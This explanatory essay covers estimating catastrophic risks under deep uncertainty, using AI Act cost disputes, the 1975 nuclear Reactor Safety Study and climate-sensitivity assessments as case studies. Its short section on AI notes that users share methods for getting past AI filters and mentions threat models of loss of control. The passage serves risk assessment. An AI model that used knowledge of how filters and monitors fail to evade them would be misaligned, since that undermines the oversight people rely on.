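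The policy was $250 billion of spending on health systems over a century. The World Bank had estimated that bringing health systems up to minimum standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because attackers could design a disease to defeat medical countermeasures. If all future generations count, the policy looks cheap in every model, at no more than $1,600 per year of life saved. The results differ much more with a 5% discount rate, which largely removes distant generations:

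| Source of the risk estimate | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Wars and terrorism | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider up to $100,000 reasonable in health care, and only the survey's figures produce a cost within that limit. Unlike the Stern Review's 0.1%, the survey's figures were still presented with their caveats when others used them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie described the survey's weaknesses again and recommended more research before anyone spent large sums on such unreliable evidence. The caveats don't change the calculated cost, however, so a reader who wants to know whether the policy meets the standard still has to decide how far to trust the guesses from the conference survey.

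### The cost side

Estimates of a policy's cost can lose their conditions in the same way. Before the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the compliance costs for the Commission and found that the rules could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, also warned that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. The centre, a think tank whose parent organisation is pro-industry, had applied the 17% to all spending on AI.

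CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) calls the €31 billion estimate grossly exaggerated. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total, and only to companies that weren't already doing anything the law required. 10% of €31 billion is about €3.1 billion, and companies' existing good practice would lower that further. The centre had also put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000. CEPS thinks the centre reached this figure by adding the highest cost of setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400, although a company that already has such a system would not pay the setup cost again.

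Tech Monitor described the €31 billion as drawing on the Commission's own impact assessment, which made the figure look official. But the 17% came from the outside study, and the centre did the multiplication. The figure was still in use in March 2026, when *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of an industry association, put it in the headline. The article never explained the figure, and its text gave a cost of €3.3 billion a year.

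CEPS's own estimate isn't a measurement either. CEPS accepts that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10%, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the draft law defined AI so broadly that it would cover much ordinary software, which would raise the cost even if the share of high-risk systems stayed the same. A tenfold error in the cost changes the break-even probability tenfold, as does a tenfold error in the loss, so cost estimates need the same scrutiny as estimates of danger.

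Compliance may also be the smaller part of a policy's cost, because if the policy delays AI, people lose whatever the AI would have done for them. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calculates the one-time risk of killing everyone that a society should accept for much faster economic growth. The acceptable risk is 33% if people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption, but 2% or less if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster than that. In the second case, it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates. A survey of AI researchers couldn't settle which figure is right, because the figures rest on different assumptions about what people want and what AI could cure.

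### Is a best guess enough?

Bayesian decision theorists hold that an official who has to decide now needs only one probability for each outcome. Suppose the risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and both seem equally likely. The overall chance of disaster is then the average, 1%, and the expected loss is the same as if the official knew that the risk was 1%. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single probability for each event. For instance, an official who accepts the $13 million and the 1% but rejects the $10 billion policy acts as if the risk were below 0.023%.

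Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's conditions in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. No single probability for black fits both choices. Bayesians usually call this a mistake, while others see it as reasonable caution about a number based on little evidence. The probability of extinction is more like that of drawing a black ball than a red one, since there is no past frequency to estimate it from.

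Robust methods replace the single probability with a range. Under a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, people judge each option by its worst expected result in that range. The rule isn't neutral, because its answer depends on which possibilities somebody has put in the range. If the risk could be anything from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%, and the policy certainly removes 1% of it, the worst case is always 77%, so using the rule amounts to believing the most alarmed expert. If the policy might instead increase the risk by 1%, people using the rule would reject it.

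Researchers at RAND developed a more informative approach, robust decision making, in which analysts test a policy against many combinations of assumptions and look for the ones that make it fail. A break-even calculation is the simplest version. Jones similarly charts the combinations of risk and effectiveness that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on such a chart, and then argue about which combination is correct.

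The *optimizer's curse*, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006, gives Bayesians their own reason to be wary of poorly founded estimates. Suppose ten policies each really return $1 for every dollar spent, but the estimates of their returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The best-looking policy will appear to return about $1.77 on average, because the policy with the highest estimate is the one with the most favourable error. The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar policies usually achieve, and to move it further when the evidence is weak. A best guess is enough for a decision only if it already includes this correction. The correction is hard to make for AI because few similar policies have known results.

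If there is good evidence that the $10 billion policy removes 1% of the risk, nearly any estimate justifies it, so the two sides may not need to settle their dispute. The dispute matters more for spending on the scale of Jones's 8% of GDP, where a reasonable change in one assumption can reduce the best amount to spend to zero.

When there is time to do research before deciding, even a strict Bayesian needs to know more than the average risk. Suppose a policy costs $500 billion and removes 1% of a risk that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Using the loss from the first example, the benefit is $44 billion if the risk is 0.1% and $884 billion if it is 2%. The average benefit is $464 billion, so an official who has to decide today should reject the policy. If research could first reveal the true risk, the official could adopt the policy only if the risk was 2%, when it is worth $384 billion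 more than it costs. That makes the research worth $192 billion on average. If the official already knew that the risk was 1.05%, the average of the two, the same research would be worth nothing. Research also loses its value if the disaster could happen before the results arrive.

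## What nuclear risk assessment learned from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, American officials had to judge the risk of a reactor meltdown, which had never happened at a large commercial plant. Engineers turned to *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), a method that calculates the frequency of accidents from the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine. The government presented the results of its 1975 Reactor Safety Study with great confidence. Four years later it withdrew much of its support for them, but it eventually made the method a regular part of regulation.

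### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel can melt if the reactor loses its cooling water. To estimate how often this will happen, an analyst draws an *event tree*, which starts with something that could cause an accident, such as a broken pipe, then traces what could happen next. The backup cooling may work or fail, and the building around the reactor may hold or leak. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence.

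To find the probability that the backup cooling fails, the analyst draws a *fault tree*, which starts from that failure and works backwards to its causes. If several things must all go wrong to cause the failure, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and can add the probabilities when they are small.

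Suppose that cooling water can reach the core through either of two backup valves, and that each valve fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mistake in maintenance. The chance that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

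or about 50 times higher. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Adding a third valve would reduce the independent estimate to one in a billion, but it would hardly change the other figure if the shared cause disables all three.

The table adds a pipe that breaks once every 100 years and, in the last row, an operator who wrongly shuts off the water once in 1,000 demands.

| Assumption | Cooling fails | Accidents by this route |
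|---|---|---|
| Valves fail independently | 1 in 1,000,000 demands | One in 100 million years |
| 5% of failures hit both valves | 1 in 20,000 | One in 2 million years |
| The same, with the operator's mistakes | 1 in 950 | One in 95,000 years |

The valves are equally reliable in all three rows. An analyst who knows their failure rate exactly can still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 if the analysis leaves out the operator.

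Early estimates made the mistake of treating failures as independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million, by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail only once in 100 years and multiplying those chances together. If 5% of those failures disabled all three subsystems, the chance would be 500 times higher.

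### Why the government wanted a number

In 1957 a government study known as WASH-740 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to put these figures in perspective. A poll of experts suggested that the probability of such an accident was around one in a million per *reactor-year* (one reactor operating for one year). *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that it could be worked out.

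An update in 1965, which the AEC didn't publish, found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. The AEC obtained two new estimates of the probability of a major accident. The first was one accident in 500 years of operation, and the second was between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per year. The estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to lead a much larger study. It involved nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. Its formal purpose was to help Congress decide whether to extend the law on compensation for nuclear accidents, but AEC leaders also hoped it would reassure the public. Commissioner James Ramey added a section, which became the executive summary, comparing the risks of nuclear power with familiar ones such as those from cars and aeroplanes.

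In May 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen told the AEC that the probability of a meltdown with serious effects on health was about one in a million. The draft study of August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the rupture of the largest pipe, which designers had worried about most. But the expected consequences of most accidents were much smaller than in WASH-740. This is a strong argument for PRA, because the calculation contradicted what experts, including the study's own director, had believed for two decades.

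### "One in five billion per year"

The final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), came out in October 1975. By then Congress had replaced the AEC as regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC announced in a press release that the chance of someone living near a nuclear plant being killed in a reactor accident was "one in five billion per year" (quoted in Hendrie, 1979, a set of documents that the NRC's chairman later sent to Congress). Among 10 million such people, this would mean one death every 500 years. The NRC also stated that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

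These passages gave no range, although the study allowed for its probability of a meltdown being wrong by a factor of five either way. The comparisons also put modelled estimates beside frequencies. The government could count deaths in plane crashes every year, whereas Rasmussen's team had calculated the figure for reactors from two plants and extended it to about 100. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC when the draft appeared, had gone further and compared the chance of a major accident with that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice, which anyone can work out from the number of cards.

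### The Lewis review

After Representative Morris Udall passed on complaints that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts, including both defenders and critics of the study, to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

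Reviewers of the study found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. The study probably underestimated common-cause failures, which made accidents look too rare. It also didn't account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which made accidents look too frequent.

One calculation shows how much the study's results depended on arbitrary choices. Rasmussen's team needed to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If 1% of single failures affected all three rods, they would all fail once in a million times. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary mean would have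 been one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and recommended giving only an upper and a lower bound in such cases.

The reviewers preferred an estimate that used operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, staff had once found a reactor's emergency shutdown system out of order during a test. If such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system would be unavailable on about 6 in 100,000 occasions when it was needed. This was four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is very little evidence, but the reviewers could check the model against it.

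Lewis and colleagues also criticised the study for extending its results from two reactors to 100. Many reactors lacked an automatic pump control that, at one of the two plants, reduced the calculated chance of a certain kind of meltdown by a factor of ten. Besides statistical problems, Lewis and colleagues found the calculations so hard to trace that other experts couldn't review them properly.

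Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study, did not object to the use of expert judgement. They pointed out that starting odds in horse races agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. Rasmussen's team had used engineers' estimates of the probabilities of individual steps, mostly of kinds the engineers had experience with, rather than guessing the probability of a meltdown as a whole. The reviewers advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

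They still considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

EPRI, the research institute of the American electric power industry, replied that the study's results were probably pessimistic. It thought the average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, an error that Lewis and colleagues had declined to quantify.

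### The instructions of January 1979

NRC staff then disagreed about what the review meant, according to the transcript of a December 1978 meeting (NRC, 1978). An official told the commissioners that people seemed to read their existing opinions into the review. The main dispute was whether staff could use the study's numbers to compare accidents with one another, even if the estimate of overall risk was unreliable.

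Lewis had told the commissioners that he was losing confidence even in comparisons between accident sequences, because the error band on one sequence might span a factor of 100. An error that affects two estimates equally doesn't change the ratio between them, but a separate error in either one can. Suppose one sequence has an estimated yearly chance of one in 10,000, and another has one in 100,000 with a band from one in a million to one in 10,000. The second could be as likely as the first. The NRC's chairman replied that one member's remarks could not outweigh the group's written report.

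On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It also stated that it didn't regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Its instructions to staff depended on the use they wanted to make of the numbers:

| Use | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other hazards | Only with the wide range of uncertainty |
| Ranking accident sequences | Allowed where they are similar enough for the available data |
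| Comparing designs or requirements | Allowed, if staff explicitly consider the criticisms |
| Giving a subsystem's absolute chance of failure | Only with adequate data, and with either a quantified uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
| Serving as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |

The NRC also told staff to send the Lewis review and the new policy statement to every known recipient of the study, and to include both documents whenever they distributed the study or its summary in future. Staff also had to check which earlier decisions had relied on the study's figures.

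The policy statement supported wider use of PRA, but the press concentrated on the rejection, with the New York Times running the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Even specialists later remembered the decision as harsher than it was. *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, which Taylor (1990) sent to the commissioners, includes a review by a committee chaired by Herbert Kouts, a former member of the Lewis group. The committee wrote that the NRC had told staff to avoid the study and its methodology. The actual instructions listed several uses of the method that staff should give special attention, including the evaluation of new designs.

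### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's announcement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps that the core needed.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important risks. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this finding. But the study had not predicted the accident's exact sequence. It had analysed a different make of reactor, and Bartel notes that it didn't include operators turning off necessary pumps because they misread a meter. It had correctly expected the containment building to hold most of the radioactive material from such an accident.

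The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but provided much less information about the absolute probability. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. Over that many reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 1.7% if the rate is one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and 0.03% if it is one in a million. A single accident was therefore strong evidence against the old belief that the rate was one in a million, but it couldn't show whether the rate was one in 17,000 or one in 1,000.

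### What regulators do with the numbers now

After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the industry extended PRA to fires, earthquakes and human error. Swedish and German companies had already changed their plant designs in response to such studies. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a complete loss of alternating current, a danger that PRAs had shown to be important.

NUREG-1150, a study of five plants completed in 1990, drew on 15 more years of research and operating data. Its results were similar to those of 1975 but indicated that the plants were somewhat safer. This time the NRC had outside committees review the drafts. Before publication, staff planned to rewrite the chapters on the study's wider implications because they did not reflect the detailed results well enough. Critics had found the same fault in the 1975 executive summary. Staff also had to update the figures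 for one plant, because its owner had promised changes that would make some of the important accidents less likely.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. For people near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million a year, 2,500 times the chance announced in 1975. A second goal sets the same percentage for cancer.

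Since deaths are hard to calculate, regulators usually work with a stand-in, the *core damage frequency*, or how often an accident severely damages a reactor's fuel. Raju gives the American goal as less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the NRC makes "risk-informed" decisions, which are never based on the calculated risk alone. A company that wants to change its plant can submit a PRA, but staff also consider whether the change would comply with existing rules, keep several layers of protection and preserve safety margins, and whether its effects would be monitored. The NRC also uses PRA to calculate how likely real incidents were to lead to core damage, which helps staff decide what kind of inspection team to send.

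### Predicted and observed accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in that time and compares them with the predictions of companies that wanted to sell new reactors to India.

| Figure | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|
| Areva's prediction for its EPR reactor | 1.4 million |
| Westinghouse's prediction for its AP1000 reactor | 2 million |
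| Draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* | 17,000 |
| Observed, all eight accidents | 1,900 |
| Observed, with the three at Fukushima counted as one | 2,500 |
| Observed, only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima | 3,000 |

If all these reactors had been as safe as Areva expected the EPR to be, the chance of even one accident would have been about 1%. Raju concludes that the record almost completely rules out accident frequencies that low, even if safety has improved greatly over time.

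The NRC has disputed comparisons of this kind. Siu and colleagues report that after the 2011 Fukushima accidents, critics complained that PRA results were far below simple statistical estimates and that PRAs had not predicted the accidents. George Apostolakis, then a commissioner, thought that the statistical comparison was oversimplified and that critics who faulted PRAs for not predicting the accidents misunderstood what the models are for. In 2013 he started the project that led to Siu and colleagues' report.

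The comparison depends on which accidents and reactors are included. In one of Raju's eight accidents, at a French reactor in 1969, 50 kg of fuel melted. This might not count as core damage under the NRC's definition, which requires enough damage to threaten the health of people outside the plant if the material escaped. The *Reactor Safety Study* also covered only American plants, where just one of the eight accidents happened. If those plants had run for about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 17,000 reactor-years would give a 21% chance of at least one, so a single accident does not contradict that rate.

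The companies' predictions are harder to defend or refute, because none of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. A new design might be much safer than the average past reactor. But no one can confirm a figure of one in 1.4 million from experience, since 400 EPRs would have to run for more than 10,000 years without an accident to support it at 95% confidence.

Fukushima also gives a reason to doubt very low figures. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Modern analysts don't assume that all failures are independent, and NUREG-1150 included external dangers. But a model that includes a tsunami still needs an estimate of how often one occurs, and that estimate can be much less certain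 than the failure rate of a generator.

On this evidence, the worldwide record is a better guide than probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to how often past reactors have had accidents. Unlike the record, though, a PRA can help a plant's owner decide whether to replace a valve or retrain the operators, even if its estimate of the total accident rate is ten times too low.

### What carries over to AI

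Lewis and colleagues said that a probabilistic risk assessment needs adequate data on failures, good computing tools, a deep enough understanding of the system to draw the event and fault trees, and a sound way of deciding what to leave out. AI developers have the computing tools but lack much of the rest.

| What PRA relies on | Nuclear plants | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Failure data for components | Records from many similar pumps and valves | Tests of filters and monitors, whose failure rates can change quickly |
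| A stable design | Plants that run for decades | New models every few months |
| Known accident sequences | Mostly traceable through pipes, power lines and procedures | Disputed, especially for loss of control |

Unlike a valve, an AI model's filter faces people who look for ways past it so they can misuse the model. If the filter stops 99 of 100 attempts in a test, the 1% failure rate describes only those attempts. It may be far too low a month later, when users have shared a method that works.

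Design changes also make the data outdated. Lewis and colleagues objected when Rasmussen's team applied results from two reactors to others of the same period. A developer that applies test results from one model to its successor may know even less about how the two models differ than Rasmussen's team knew about how the reactors differed.

The lack of known accident sequences is probably the most serious problem. Carlsmith's six steps to an AI catastrophe form a path through an event tree, and it is easy to multiply their probabilities. But most of the steps concern things that have never happened, so they are more like the bursting of a pressure vessel than the failure of a pump, which happens often enough for engineers to measure its rate.

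The logic of the trees applies unchanged to AI. Two monitors based on the same model may fail from a common cause, just like two valves that the same technician maintains. Relative comparisons can also work. A developer can run the same attacks against two versions of a safeguard and learn which stops more. An AI safety case could include such a comparison even if nobody can defend an absolute probability of disaster.

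Nuclear engineers also lacked some of the data they needed in 1972. Rasmussen warned at the start that the result would lack precision, and the AEC adviser who recruited him wondered whether they should begin before they knew how. The study still identified the small pipe breaks and human errors that mattered at Three Mile Island. A fault tree for an AI system could similarly show that several safeguards depend on one filter, even if the system's developers can only roughly bound how often that filter fails.

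## What climate science did with model results

Nuclear engineers can compare their estimates with the records of several hundred reactors, but climate scientists have only one Earth and can't double its carbon dioxide, wait for centuries and then repeat the experiment. *Climate sensitivity*, probably the best-known number in the field, is the average warming of the Earth's surface that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at the new level. The extra carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming by itself, and the rest depends on *feedbacks*. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

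### Five simulations and two margins

In July 1979, nine scientists chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), relied mainly on five simulations from two American laboratories, led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen.

| Simulation | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Where the panel found it |
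|---|---|---|
| Manabe 1 | About 3 °C, for one hemisphere | Published paper |
| Manabe 2 | About 3 °C, for one hemisphere | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe 3 | About 2 °C, half the result for a fourfold increase | Personal communication |
| Hansen 1 | 3.5 °C | Research proposal |
| Hansen 2 | 3.9 °C | Personal communication |

The panel thought that Hansen's models probably exaggerated some feedbacks and Manabe's understated them. It therefore took 2 °C from Manabe as a lower bound, and 3.5 °C from the more realistic of Hansen's models as an upper bound. It subtracted 0.5 °C at the low end for other errors and added 1 °C at the high end, where it was less sure about the effects of high clouds. This gave 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C. The panel called its use of the models as bounds "at best informed guesses".

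The panel had better grounds for expecting that the warming would not be negligible. Much simpler models gave similar results, for reasons physicists could follow, and the panel had looked for an overlooked effect that might cancel the warming and found none.

Even specialists can forget how the panel got its range. Gavin Schmidt, who worked at the laboratory that had produced Hansen's simulations, recalled in *Climate sensitivity* (2006) that Charney had taken 2 °C from Manabe and 4 °C from Hansen and added half a degree on either side. This also gives 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but it leaves out the panel's larger allowance for high clouds.

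### The same numbers with new meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, adopted Charney's range. The IPCC's chart of sensitivity assessments begins with his report.

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate | What the range stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Near 3 °C | A "probable error" |
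| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 2.5 °C | Model results and judgement, with no stated probability |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5 °C | 3 °C | A chance of at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | None | A chance of at least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 3 °C | A chance of at least 66% |

In statistics, half of all errors fall within the "probable error". If Charney's panel meant the term literally, and errors follow a bell curve, its 66% range would have been about 0.9 to 5.1 °C. The IPCC's 2013 range would then have been a stronger claim than the panel's, although the numbers were the same.

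In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues published a study in *Social Studies of Science* on why the range had lasted. They called the range an *anchoring device*. Climate science had changed greatly in two decades, but scientists had kept the same numbers by changing what the numbers covered. The stable range also helped modellers, other scientists and officials work together without agreeing on exactly what it meant.

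According to Lahn's summary of the study in *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. Writers of assessments then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC and had sat on Charney's panel, made its estimated range one of his main messages to governments at the first UN climate conference. By then people understood climate sensitivity as a "measurable property" of the climate, which created a demand for scientists to determine its value precisely.

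The 2021 range lies entirely inside Charney's, so the 1979 guesses were good. But the repeated agreement in between was weak confirmation, because each assessment started from the one before it. Some researchers also thought the official range was too narrow. *Climate change and the Precautionary Principle* (Van der Sluijs and Turkenburg, 2006) cites one study with sensitivities of up to 11.5 °C. Across eight attempts to assign probabilities, the value that sensitivity had only a 5% chance of exceeding ranged from about 5 to 9 °C.

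### How the IPCC narrowed the range

Some of the very high values came from the starting assumptions. In the discussion below Schmidt's article, the climate scientist James Annan explained that several studies had begun by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 20 °C as equally likely. This makes 10 to 20 °C ten times as likely as 2.5 to 3.5 °C before anyone looks at the data, though it may look like admitting ignorance.

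Annan and Julia Hargreaves instead combined three sources of evidence about climate sensitivity. Schmidt gives the ranges as 1 to 10 °C from twentieth-century warming, 1.5 to 6 °C from the effects of volcanic eruptions, and −0.6 to 6.1 °C from the last ice age. Combining the three gave a narrower range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, because a very high sensitivity would have to fit all of them.

Combining estimates reduces the uncertainty this way only if their errors are independent. Three independent estimates with an uncertainty of ±1.5 °C each combine to ±1.5/√3, or about ±0.9 °C, but if they share the same error, the uncertainty stays at ±1.5 °C. Another reader, Paul Baer, suspected that the three estimates shared errors, for instance in how scientists estimate the heating effect of gases in each period. Annan saw no good reason to expect this, and noted that errors in opposite directions would make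 the combined uncertainty smaller than calculated.

A much larger review led by Steven Sherwood, *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, tackled the same problem in 2020. It acknowledges that no single line of evidence is conclusive, that most scientists fully understand only one or a few lines, and that judgement can therefore play a large part. In the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, the chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, shows what each line can contribute.

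The estimate from recent warming uses the conservation of energy:

sensitivity = *F*₂ × Δ*T*/(Δ*F* − Δ*N*)

Here *F*₂ is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.93 watts per square metre. Δ*T* is the warming since the late nineteenth century, 1.03 °C on average for 2006–2019. Δ*F* is the extra heating from all causes over the same period, 2.20 watts per square metre, and Δ*N* is the part still going into the oceans and ice, 0.59 watts per square metre. The result is 3.93 × 1.03/(2.20 − 0.59), or about 2.5 °C.

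The least certain input is Δ*F*, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much pollution particles have cooled the planet. With the lowest value in its range, 1.53 watts, the formula gives 4.3 °C, and with the highest, 2.91 watts, it gives 1.7 °C. Lowering Δ*F* moves the answer much further than raising it by the same amount, which is why this method rules out low sensitivities more firmly than high ones.

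Researchers have tested the formula inside climate models, where they know the right answer. In one model with a sensitivity of 5.0 °C, the formula gave only 1.8 °C, because the ocean has so far warmed most in places where warming sends a lot of heat back to space. This pattern will probably change. When Forster and colleagues allowed for that, one version of the estimate rose from 2.5 to 3.5 °C and its upper limit from 4.8 to 13.8 °C.

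Scientists needed other evidence to limit the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. Adding up what they know about each feedback gives a central value of about 3.4 °C and a range of 2.2 to 7.7 °C. Past climates limit the upper end more, because a very high sensitivity would have made the last ice age colder than the geological evidence indicates. The IPCC combined the lines of evidence to reach a range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and a wider range of 2 to 5 °C that it considered at least 90% likely to contain the true value.

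The IPCC has not revised this range, but researchers have proposed both lower and higher estimates. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reworked Sherwood's analysis and got about 2.2 °C. Sherwood and Chris Forest later called his changes differences of opinion that had little effect on the outcome. In *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025), Lewis maintains that he corrected errors, some of which significantly affected the results. Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for about 4.8 °C, based on past climates. A 2024 study by Vincent Cooper and colleagues reconsidered the ice-age evidence and lowered the best estimate slightly, to 2.9 °C. Because the data and methods are public, other scientists can work out which choices produce the differences.

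### Why it did not average the models

In earlier reports, the IPCC mostly weighted climate models equally, a practice that critics called "model democracy". This became a problem when a new generation of models arrived shortly before the 2021 report. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of them had climate sensitivities above 5 °C. Many of these "hot" models reproduced past temperatures poorly. Models also share code and ideas, so their results aren't independent.

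Some climate models projected more warming than their earlier versions because modellers had made certain clouds more like those in satellite images, which strengthened a feedback. A model can therefore get better at matching one kind of observation and worse at forecasting global temperature.

For its main projections, the IPCC gave more weight to models that matched observed warming, and combined them with a simple model tuned to the assessed sensitivity. This lowered projected warming by 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C relative to the raw average, depending on emissions. The IPCC published this adjustment only for global average temperature and sea level, so researchers who study floods or harvests still had to use the original models, and many kept averaging all of them. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* describes a study that combined high emissions with about 18 °C of warming by 2300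 and projected a mass extinction in the oceans.

In a Nature comment, *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urge other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. They suggest leaving out models whose short-term warming falls outside the IPCC's likely range, which removes about 40% of them. This also discards useful information, since a model that warms too much can still simulate rainfall well. Researchers can instead compare all the models at the same amount of warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each one reaches it. Hausfather and colleagues would keep the hot models for studying unlikely disasters, because a climate sensitivity above 5 °C is still possible.

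### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the impacts of climate change stated that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner was very high if warming continued at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation charity. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in New Scientist, which was based on comments by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. The IPCC's wording closely matched another 1999 article, in the Indian magazine Down to Earth.

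The next sentence in the IPCC volume was a prediction that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. The Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov gave the same two areas in a 1996 report, but he gave the year as 2350 and was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. The Himalaya has only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers. Graham Cogley and colleagues traced these sources in 2010 and pointed out that, for the prediction to come true, the glaciers would have to melt 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999.

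Before publication, one reviewer pointed out that the glaciers couldn't both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, but it stayed in the report. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

Some critics then used the mistake to dismiss the IPCC's work in general. That was also unjustified, because the date appeared in one paragraph of a 938-page volume and no other major conclusion depended on it. The IPCC's separate volume on physical science, which covered glaciers in detail, did not include the date.

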